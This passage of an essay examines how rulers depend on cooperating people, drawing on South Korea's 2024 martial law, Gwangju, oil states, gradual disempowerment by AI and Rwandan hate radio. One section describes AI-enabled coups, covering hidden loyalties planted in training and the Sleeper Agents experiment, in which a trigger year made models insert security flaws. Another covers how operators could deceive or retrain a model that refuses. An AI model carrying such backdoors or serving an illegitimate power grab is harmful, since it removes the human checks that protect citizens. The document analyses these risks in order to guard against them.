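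Yoon began with the advantages Singh associates with success, since he was president and had the defence minister and army chief on his side. But he never convinced the rest of the military that he was certain to succeed. Anyone with a phone could watch lawmakers climbing the fence, so every officer knew that the outcome was still open and that his colleagues knew it too. The vote at 1.01 a.m. then gave them a clear reason to stop. In Weingast's model, a limit works best when everyone can tell that a ruler has broken it, and after the vote nobody could easily claim to think that martial law was still valid.

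Yoon's guards changed their behaviour in a similar way the following month. On 3 January 2025 they and some soldiers formed a human wall at his residence and turned back the investigators who had come to detain him. On 15 January the investigators returned with a much larger police force, and most of the guards stood aside. Their employer and duties were the same, but by then they had much less reason to think he could hold out.

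### Gwangju, May 1980

Troops have also obeyed in South Korea. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army in December 1979, and on 17 May 1980 he extended martial law to the whole country. Soldiers arrested opposition leaders and kept lawmakers out of the National Assembly so it could not vote against him. On 18 May students demonstrated in the south-western city of Gwangju, and paratroopers attacked them and bystanders with clubs and bayonets. On 21 May soldiers fired into a crowd outside the provincial government building. Residents seized weapons and drove the troops out of the centre, but the army retook the city on 27 May. Officials have confirmed more than 160 civilian deaths, but other estimates are much higher.

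The paratroopers, like many of the soldiers at the Assembly in 2024, belonged to the special forces. Their officers had told them that they were fighting communist rioters. Censors kept the killings out of the newspapers, and the army cut the city's long-distance telephone lines, so few people elsewhere knew enough to object. Ahn Byung-ha, the provincial police chief, refused to arm his men against the demonstrators. The military dismissed and tortured him, and his refusal did not spread.

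Chun became president later that year. A court convicted him in 1996, and although he was pardoned the next year, the officers of 2024 had grown up in a country that condemned what his soldiers had done. In the example above, this made the −10 more believable. The sentences of 2026 may do the same for future officers, who can also see from Jung Sung-woo's acquittal that objecting can protect them. At his appeal hearing, the former police chief Cho Ji-ho said he regretted not opposing the orders, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

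### Coups with AI in place of soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen without such people. Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In an interview about the report, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he said that until now anyone seizing power has needed many others to cooperate or at least stand aside. He and his co-authors think AI could remove this need, and they describe three main risks.

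In the first, a leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal to him alone. Suppose Yoon had sent armed drones and robots that obeyed him directly. No colonel would have been there to say the task was too difficult, and the machines would have obeyed regardless of who was likely to win. This could matter even if the military were only partly automated. Plotters have sometimes taken power with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in barracks, so a ruler with a few battalions of obedient machines might only need to make human soldiers hesitate.

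The second risk is hidden loyalty. Someone who helps train an AI system could build in a loyalty that appears only in certain circumstances. The system would pass its tests and do ordinary work in ministries and military bases until the plotter wanted to use it. If it helped to build its successors, it could also pass the loyalty on to them. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that the basic mechanism is possible. They trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Their models were much less capable than a system that could run a coup, but such a system might hide its purpose better.

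The third risk is exclusive access. A few people at a company or in a government may be able to use a powerful new system before the public knows about it. They could put the equivalent of thousands of skilled strategists, hackers and weapons designers to work on a plan without recruiting anybody. Madison expected conspirators to trust each other less as they needed more partners, but plotters with such a system would need very few.

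Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards against each of these risks. Developers and governments should agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, and military AI should obey the law rather than any individual. Independent experts should examine systems for hidden loyalties, and strong security should stop insiders from secretly altering them. To limit exclusive access, companies should share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies and be open about what their systems can do. Governments should also buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's system would not affect the whole force.

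These measures copy restraints that already apply to people, but the leader they are meant to restrain may be the one who decides whether to adopt them. A president who wants loyal machines will not willingly pay for an audit that could expose their loyalty, so legislatures would have to require the safeguards before the machines enter service.

### Presidents and companies

Automation could expand a ruler's power without a coup. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI eliminates these constraints. The title refers to the "unitary executive" theory, which holds that the US president may direct everyone in the executive branch. In practice no president can do this, because the branch has about two million civilian employees, too many for one person to supervise. They interpret the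 president's instructions, carry out some slowly, and leak others to the press. An AI system could apply one person's view of the law to every tax return and visa application at once.

Some of the resistance that automation would remove is worth losing. Officials also delay lawful policies that voters have chosen, and an elected president can fairly complain when they do. But the ability to delay lawful orders also lets officials delay unlawful ones, and automation would let the president carry out both quickly. Courts and Congress would keep their formal powers, but if the government can deport people within a week, a court that takes three weeks to stop the order does little for those already deported.

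Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries more about the company that makes the AI. She expects governments to depend increasingly on AI to protect them against other AI, for example by finding software flaws or defending against drones. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, so their products are similar. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in capability. A three-month lead makes a company's system about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

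Other AI systems might then be useless for defence against the leading company's. A government would have to buy that company's system to protect itself from it, and its soldiers and police would depend on one supplier. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be run by "foreign double agents". Alternatively, the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop its own weapons.

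One remedy would be to keep several companies level with each other. Cotra thinks such a balance is hard to engineer, and that a close race leaves companies less time to make their systems safe. She prefers two rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody has exclusive access to it. The second would require them to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. Both rules would need an independent party to check compliance.

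The first rule would do the most to keep capabilities comparable, but only among buyers who can pay for enough computing power, and it would also let more people buy dangerous abilities. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called Linch thought it more likely that governments would take over the companies, wholly or partly. The danger would then come from heads of government again.

### An estimate of 23 per cent

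*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Heads of government account for more than half of this risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, because a company must first get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

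The author's 23 per cent figure assumes that superintelligence will arrive this century and that people will solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what those in control of them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that both assumptions hold would halve the figure to 11.5 per cent. If either assumption fails, small groups might still seize power with weaker AI, or people might lose control to AI systems that do not share their goals.

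The number combines the author's own judgements with a simple model whose inputs are also personal judgements. The model can make the author's opinions consistent, but no more accurate than the guesses behind them. The author gives wide ranges, and another careful person could easily arrive at 5 per cent or 50. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, and it conflicts with Cotra's emphasis on companies. The author and Cotra disagree mainly about timing. A government can stop a company that it sees becoming dangerous, but in Cotra's scenario the company may go from a modest lead to an overwhelming one before officials understand what is happening.

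South Korea gives some reason to worry about elected leaders, since Yoon was one. He already had the legal right to command the army, which a company's chief executive would not have at the start. But he lacked forces that would obey him without hesitating, and a head of government who allied with an AI company would have them.

### AI that refuses

Automated forces would not necessarily obey every order. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its AI system, Claude, to behave. The constitution says that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to help them, and it asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands". Like a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge the legitimacy of an attempt to gain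 power by whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can hold the powerful to account, and whether they are acting openly.

Such a system would have some advantages over a human official. It has no salary to lose, no family to protect, and no need to guess whether its colleagues will refuse. If every copy of a model applied the same rule, they would all refuse together, which frightened officials rarely do. In Dragu and Polborn's account, officials need common knowledge of the law to refuse together.

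The same uniformity becomes a weakness when the rule fails. Suppose a hundred officers each have a 10 per cent chance of refusing an order, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000. If copies of one AI model held all hundred jobs, and the model also had a 10 per cent chance of refusing but every copy always decided alike, the chance that all of them obey would be 90 per cent. Real officers influence each other, so the chance that they all obey is higher than one in 38,000, but a single flaw or clever deception would not usually affect all of them. Using several suppliers with differently trained models would restore some of this variety.

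AI systems can also be deceived about the facts. Kim Jeong-geun may have believed that he was following a lawful order in an emergency, and a model inside a military network would have only the information its operators gave it. They might tell it that terrorists had occupied the Assembly. The model could ask for confirmation, but in a real attack people might die during the delay, so its operators would have a good reason to want it to stop asking.

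Retraining is a deeper problem, because a developer can change a model's values, while nobody could have changed Colonel Cho's conscience in the hours before he reached the Assembly. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to object openly to orders it thinks wrong, but not to resist when Anthropic legitimately tries to correct, retrain or shut it down. The reason is sound: a model with mistaken values would otherwise resist correction, and a model that nobody could correct would itself dominate people. But this means the model's refusal is only as secure as the process that trains it. The constitution also covers Anthropic's general models but not some that it trains for special purposes. A government that wanted an obedient model could ask for one of those or go to another developer.

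AI that can refuse orders is therefore worth having, but this safeguard works best where someone other than the ruler controls the training and outsiders can test the trained systems. Without those conditions, a ruler whose machines would not arrest the legislature could replace them with machines that would.

### The case for one ruler

The 2026 essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that preventing concentration may be the wrong aim, because giving one person or a small group control of an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI) may be the least bad of the practical options.

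The essay's author thinks that most people are fairly kind when they feel safe, and that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would probably become kinder over the centuries. Past rulers had to compete for power and could lose their lives if they lost it. Flatterers also misled them, which contributed to disasters such as the famines under Mao. According to the essay, the worst cruelty mostly served some purpose, such as getting rubber for Leopold II. By this argument, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could learn the truth by asking for it, and could make everybody rich while giving up almost nothing himself.

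The essay also argues that if many people control AI systems that can improve themselves and invent new weapons, one of those people may be vicious enough to use the weapons. It compares such AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody else can stop, the risk with a hundred holders is about 63 per cent. The essay argues that preventing this would require someone to watch everyone constantly, and that the watcher would then hold concentrated power anyway.

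This is a serious objection to handing out the most dangerous systems freely, but there are options between one ruler and a hundred unsupervised ones. For example, several governments could hold such systems jointly, with each able to block their use. The essay itself ranks a small cooperative group above one person, and a group directed by a democratic process much higher still. The 63 per cent figure also holds only if defenders can never stop an attack, which is the point in dispute.

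The claim about kindness has less evidence behind it. The author puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent for the people most likely to gain control, but admits having spent limited time on the question. Nobody has ever held secure and absolute power, so the evidence is indirect. Leopold was in no danger of being killed by the Congolese and could have lived comfortably without their rubber, yet he wanted more. A ruler who already had every material thing might still want obedience or worship, and the essay's list of dangers includes both a demand for adulation and a refusal ever to correct a moral mistake.

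Yoon's opponents could correct his mistake within six hours because he needed soldiers who could hesitate. In the essay's future, the ruler would need neither his subjects' labour nor their loyalty, so how he treated them would depend entirely on what he wanted. By Pettit's definition, even a kind ruler in that position would dominate everyone else. The essay's author would accept this in exchange for safety.

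## Oil states, and economies that could run on AI

Rulers need money as well as soldiers. In most countries the money comes largely from people who work, so a ruler who drives away engineers, doctors and shopkeepers loses part of his income. Oil can free him from this dependence. States funded by oil are therefore the nearest thing to a test of how governments might behave if AI systems did most of the work.

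### Why taxpayers have leverage

Around 1910 Mubarak, the ruler of Kuwait, raised taxes on pearling, the town's main industry. Several of the richest pearl merchants left for Bahrain with their boats and crews. Mubarak had nobody to replace them, so he dropped the taxes and asked them to come back. Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, and its rulers soon had far more money than the merchants had ever paid them, so merchants had much less influence over them by threatening to leave.

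An example with invented numbers shows how the bargain works. Suppose a ruler has an income of 100, and skilled taxpayers demand an elected assembly that would cost him 10. If he refuses, they will emigrate, hide their earnings or work less, and he will lose a third of his tax revenue. If all his income comes from taxes, he would lose about 33 by refusing, so he accepts. If 80 comes from oil and 20 from taxes, he would lose only about 7, so he refuses. Accepting is better for him only if taxes provide more than 30 per cent of his income.

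Oil also gives rulers money to spend on staying in power. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) describes rulers who buy support with jobs and subsidies, pay for larger security forces, and keep businesses and civic groups dependent on the government. Political scientists call a country that lives mainly on such income a "rentier state", because the money is more like a landlord's rent than a wage.

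Some specialists doubt the link between taxes and representation. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not demands for democracy. Taxpayers may use their leverage to get lower taxes without gaining a vote, as the pearl merchants did.

### A dispute over two centuries of data

Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its oil, gas and coal exports as a share of the economy. Countries with more of these exports were less democratic five years later, even after he allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich industrial countries, and how democratic they had been to begin with. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale.

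He also looked for the reason oil had this effect. When he added personal and corporate taxes to the calculation, oil's estimated effect shrank by 17 per cent, which suggests that low taxes explain a modest part of it. Government spending and military budgets each explained less.

He reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past. This showed a weakness in his method, because countries differ in lasting ways that no list of controls fully captures. For example, a country with bad courts may fail to attract any industry except oil and may also stay a dictatorship, even if oil does nothing to keep the dictator in power.

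Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built their challenge on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800 and followed countries over time. In their main test, which covered 163 countries, more oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals. Democracy seemed to fall in only eight of them as resource wealth rose. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

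Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, answered Haber and Menaldo using their own data and raised two objections. The first is that following oil states alone doesn't show how they changed relative to other states. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states democratized further and faster.

Their second objection is that if oil strengthens rulers by giving them money, it should not have done so before they received that money. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and in poorer countries a handful of foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

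The table shows the chance, in an average year, that a country became a democracy.

| Period | Less than $100 of oil per person | More than $100 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether a country became a democracy. At the rates of transition after 1980, a country with little oil would have about a 53 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years, and a major producer about 14 per cent.

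Andersen and Ross also repeated the comparison of each country with its own past, but let the effect of oil change around 1980. They then found a negative effect, though its size depends heavily on the year they chose for the change. A large rise in oil income, of about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by almost five points if it came in 1984. Oil explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in scores within the oil countries after 1984. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove the takeovers were the cause, because they lack good data on nationalisation.

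Their reply still seems the better reading of the evidence, since it explains why the two earlier studies disagreed, but the tendency it describes has many exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that in Latin America, dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Ross (2013) later reviewed the field in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Andersen and Ross add that oil seems to have no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

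### Norway and Oman

When Norway discovered a large oil field in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a press that scrutinized both. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the finance ministry, gives these as reasons other countries may find it hard to copy Norway. Norway saves most of its oil income in a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and parliament decides how much of it to spend each year.

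Norway was also fairly rich by then, which probably helped. Ross's model predicts that a big oil discovery lowers a very poor country's score by almost a full point on his ten-point scale, but lowers a middle-income country's score by less than a fifth of a point.

Norway's success shows that voters who already control a government can keep control of a windfall. It is weaker evidence about a country that no longer needs its people, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue and the government still depends on Norwegians who work. In the invented example above, a ruler with that mix of income would still have to bargain.

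Oman found oil before it had any such institutions. Sultan Qaboos took power from his father in 1970, during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar, and ruled until 2020. He quickly built schools, roads and hospitals. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and also had a long-serving autocrat.

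| | Deaths of young children per 1,000 births, 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

These figures contradict *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, which says most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A ruler with oil does not have to neglect his people. Eibl and Hertog think that oil rulers provide generous welfare when they have reason to fear a revolt, as Qaboos did in Dhofar. When Omanis protested in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs within days.

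But Omanis cannot vote the sultan out, political parties are illegal, and people have gone to prison for insulting him. By Pettit's definition, he dominates them however well he provides for them. The state needs relatively little from their work, so what leverage they have comes from their ability to cause trouble.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly as a side effect of needing people. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

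In their example, farmers, sailors and baristas supply coffee mostly to benefit themselves, and they serve the drinker because she has money, which she earns by doing useful work. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. If AI did her job, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and over time businesses would produce more of what those owners, or the AI systems themselves, wanted to buy.

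This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. A company that has a person check every decision loses business to a faster rival that doesn't. Students who expect AI to do accountancy stop training as accountants, which leaves fewer good accountants and gives firms another reason to use AI. People as a whole could lose influence even while each system does exactly what its owner asks, so aligning each system separately would not prevent this.

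Governments would change for similar reasons. A state that taxed AI companies would need educated citizens less, and it could replace with AI the officials and soldiers who now sometimes refuse orders. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to explain the law to them and write new laws. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as existing governments that answer less to their citizens because they depend on them less.

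The cultural part of the argument has less evidence. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas without people. The paper's nearest example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and online posts about it became training data for later models, and some models from other companies would imitate it after a few lines of prompting. The episode did little harm, and people did most of the spreading.

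A government could tax AI companies and give the money to everyone, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Alaska has a small version of this arrangement, and has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote him out, an option people without a vote would not have had, and he abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018.

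### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base the argument on what governments and companies gain from people. A government pays for schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and a company pays good salaries because its staff could work for a competitor. If AI does the work, both reasons disappear. Drago and Laine accept that parents may still want a human teacher, but they worry that nobody with money will have a reason to pay for the school.

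They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. AI could keep improving and could do those jobs too. Even a government's fear of revolt, which helped Omanis, would weaken if the government could watch everybody and send drones against a crowd.

*The Intelligence Curse* also suggests tracking the share of government revenue that comes from company taxes to tell whether this is happening. In 2022 that share was 11.5 per cent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. If AI raised the share from company taxes in rich countries towards that level, their governments would depend much less on workers. The measure is useful, though a government could also raise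 company taxes for ordinary political reasons.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Drago and Laine expect it to happen unless people act to prevent it. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, discusses a similar collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

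In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) worked out what would happen to pay if people discovered how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the supply of computing power kept growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live music or hospitality, which does not.

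In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. People may also keep some supplementary work, because computing power is more useful elsewhere. In either case, a worker's pay has a ceiling:

wage ≤ value of a unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker.

Suppose an employer can replace a bookkeeper with $30,000 of computing a year. He won't pay her more than that, however rich the economy becomes. Hiring her is still useful to him, since it frees computing power for something else, but her pay stops growing with the economy.

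Total output in the model becomes the sum of what machines and people contribute. In this example, replacing all human workers would take 100 units of computing.

| Computing in use | Workers' share of output | Output lost if half of all workers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 1% | 0.5% |

The last column matters most for domination. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, so diversity of capability still gives them leverage. In his AGI economy, a general strike would be a nuisance at first and would eventually have little or no effect.

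Restrepo is more hopeful about living standards than Drago and Laine, who fear that most people could not earn enough to live on. He shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always go back to producing things the old way, so an efficient market must pay them at least what they could earn by doing that. Some workers could still lose a great deal, especially if AI learned their jobs suddenly.

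The argument also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If data centres and farms compete for the same land and electricity, producing things the old way may become too expensive. Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of these resources too, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run businesses would outbid people for them. But even if Restrepo is right about pay, workers would be roughly like Omanis, comfortable but with little power to make anyone listen to them.

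### Is AI like oil?

An oil field belongs to whoever controls the land above it, but several companies can build similar AI systems. Competition may then push prices down, so that users gain much of the benefit and no company earns profits as large as Saudi Arabia's from oil. This would limit the power of AI companies, but it would not restore workers' leverage, because employers can replace workers more readily when AI is cheaper.

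People can also use AI themselves. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI helps all political actors pursue the goals they already had. It helps foreign spies write propaganda and candidates with little money produce advertisements and talk to voters. *Building Political Superintelligence* expresses hope that AI will inform citizens as printing and newspapers did. It cites research by James Snyder and David Strömberg, who found that members of Congress work harder for their districts when local newspapers cover them thoroughly.

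Better information clearly helps people who can already vote a politician out, but it does less for people who have no vote and whose work nobody needs. The benefit also depends on who gets the better tools. If AI makes a citizen ten times as effective and her government a thousand times as effective, the government's advantage over her grows a hundredfold.

Ownership could spread too. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. Shares that people own outright might be safer than a dividend that a governor can cut, but owners still depend on courts and police to defend their property. Drago and Laine want technology to make workers more capable instead of replacing them, and institutions to be more democratic. Norway's voters controlled the state before the oil money arrived, and the country's experience suggests that this order matters.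 Voters in existing democracies start from the same position with AI.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most direct criticism of gradual disempowerment in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without serious resistance, which is not how people have behaved during earlier upheavals. People form movements, organise against each other, and respond to the effects they expect from a technology before those effects occur. Jedlička calls a sudden social break caused by such expectations a "social singularity", and thinks it could come before the technology does.

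The 2023 strike by American film and television writers gives some support to this view. It lasted 148 days, and the resulting contract stopped studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts in place of writers. AI had replaced few writers by then, so they were acting mostly on what they expected. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion. That may happen, but it doesn't justify leaving resistance out of the forecast.

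Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. The writers won because the studios still needed scripts and could not yet get good ones from a machine. A strike called after writers were no longer needed would have cost the studios nothing. His criticism gives reason to think a slow, unopposed decline is less likely, but the theory still implies that people should bargain while their work is still needed.

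Early measurements suggest that workers had lost little of their leverage by late 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear disruption to the American labour market as a whole. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are useful as a baseline but are a poor guide to its present effect.

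## Radio in Rwanda and experiments on communication networks

The film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 needed to reach each other quickly, and so do people who want to dominate others. Faster communication could therefore help either side, as Madison recognised in his essays on distance and newspapers. Researchers have measured both effects in Africa, using differences in access caused by hills that blocked a radio signal and lightning that slowed the arrival of mobile phones.

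Speed might also reduce useful differences of opinion. People who can all see each other's answers may settle on the first good one. Several experiments have tested this, but they measured how well groups solve problems, not whether people who think alike are easier to dominate.

### Hills that blocked a radio station

In 1994 roughly a tenth of Rwandans were Tutsi and most of the rest were Hutu. On 6 April someone shot down the plane of the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Within days Hutu extremists took over the government and began a campaign to kill the Tutsi. Soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least 500,000 people before a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated the government in July.

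The extremists had run their own radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), since July 1993. It attracted listeners with popular music and gossip, and its presenters called Tutsis cockroaches. During the genocide they called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the government would not punish killing or looting. They also threatened Hutus who refused to take part. In the capital, Kigali, they sometimes broadcast the names of people to attack and where to find them.

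The station's effect is hard to measure because its founders may have put the transmitters where people were already hostile to Tutsis. *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott, addresses this problem by comparing villages whose reception differed because of Rwanda's hills. Suppose two villages in the same district are equally far from a transmitter and equally high up, but one gets a poor signal because a hill blocks it. The hill's location has nothing to do with politics, so if fewer people in that village joined the killing, the poor signal is a likely explanation.

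He calculated how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM and compared villages within the same district, allowing for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence in each village. Full coverage raised participation by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the effect on the whole country was smaller, and he estimated that RTLM accounted for about 10 per cent of participants, or 51,000 people.

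Yanagizawa-Drott also checked whether radio reception alone could explain the result. Radio Rwanda, the government's main station, was much less extreme, and receiving it had no significant effect on participation. RTLM's effect was weaker where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school. He suggests that people who could read had other sources of news, since Rwanda had at least 30 independent newspapers. Radio was usually the only source for people who couldn't read.

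### Direct persuasion and spread between villages

A broadcast can increase violence in two ways. It can directly persuade listeners to join the killing in their own village, and those listeners can recruit men in a neighboring village where nobody can receive the station. To separate the two effects, Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether violence in a village depended on how many people in the surrounding villages had reception.

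| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Due to RTLM | Through direct persuasion | Through spread from nearby villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militias and other organised groups | 77,000 | 22,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| Individuals outside these groups | 433,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | none found |

For the militias, spread between villages mattered almost three times as much as direct persuasion. This spread reached only about ten kilometres, which makes sense if men carried the message themselves. One killer told an interviewer that the enthusiasm of militiamen from outside was the hardest pressure he and his neighbours faced.

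Militia violence also rose sharply where most of a village had reception, but hardly at all where only a small part did, as one would expect if the radio helped people coordinate. A man who hears a call to attack, and knows that his neighbours have heard it too, can expect them to join in. The soldiers Singh studied joined a coup when they thought that others would, and RTLM told its listeners that the government had already taken a side. But the evidence for the sharp rise is thin, because only 104 of the villages had reception in half their area or more.

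### What the critics leave standing

The political scientist Scott Straus argues in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that the evidence contradicts the many writers who have treated RTLM as a main cause of the genocide. In 2002 he surveyed 210 randomly chosen perpetrators in 15 prisons. None named radio broadcasts as the most important reason they took part. Most said that an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. When he asked directly whether the radio had led them to join the attacks, about 15 per cent said yes.

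Straus also notes that most of the killing took place in April, but the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. The record is poor, however, because he had transcripts of 34 broadcasts and only four are known to come from the first month. He concludes that radio had a small but real effect, mostly by helping extremists gain the upper hand over moderate Hutus. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) repeats this judgement and calls the effects "conditional and marginal".

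This is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's finding than it first appears. If radio caused 10 per cent of participation, it was not the main cause. A man recruited by his neighbour would also truthfully give the neighbour as his reason for joining, even if the neighbour joined because of the radio. The two researchers do disagree about the power of the station's transmitters. Yanagizawa-Drott used official data in which the mountain transmitter has ten times the power of the one in Kigali. Straus cites a radio technician who testified that the mountain transmitter was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, Yanagizawa-Drott's calculations of who could hear RTLM are wrong for many villages.

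Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that people who could receive a station did not necessarily listen to it. People in nearby countries carried radios to the fields, and many Rwandans farmed on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys. Some listeners also told others what they had heard. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told everyone the news.

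This objection could mean that the estimate is too low, because if people in villages with poor coverage heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages understates radio's effect. The estimate would be too high only if the errors were related to something that also affected violence. Danning suggests that this could have happened because the government had encouraged people to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, but he has no direct evidence that it happened.

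He also tested how often Yanagizawa-Drott's model could tell which of two villages had more participants. It was right 64.4 per cent of the time with the data on radio reception and 64.5 per cent without them. This result damages the claim that RTLM was the main cause. It is much weaker evidence against an effect of 10 per cent, because the many other differences between villages can easily hide a modest effect.

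The figure of 51,000 is therefore best read as a rough estimate. Local organisers would probably have carried out most of the genocide without RTLM, but the station seems to have led tens of thousands more people to take part, some of whom recruited others.

### Mobile phones and protest

RTLM's owners could speak to everyone at once, and their victims could not use the station to answer or organise. Mobile phones let anyone call anyone, so they might also help people resist a government. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) tested this across Africa for the years 1998 to 2012, when basic mobile networks were spreading quickly.

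The researchers compared small areas within the same country, using maps of phone coverage and news reports of protests. Phone companies may have built first in cities, where people protest more anyway. To get around this problem, the researchers used lightning, much as hills were used in the Rwanda research. Lightning damages phone equipment, so places with frequent storms got coverage more slowly. Before mobile phones arrived, places with more lightning had neither more nor fewer protests than others.

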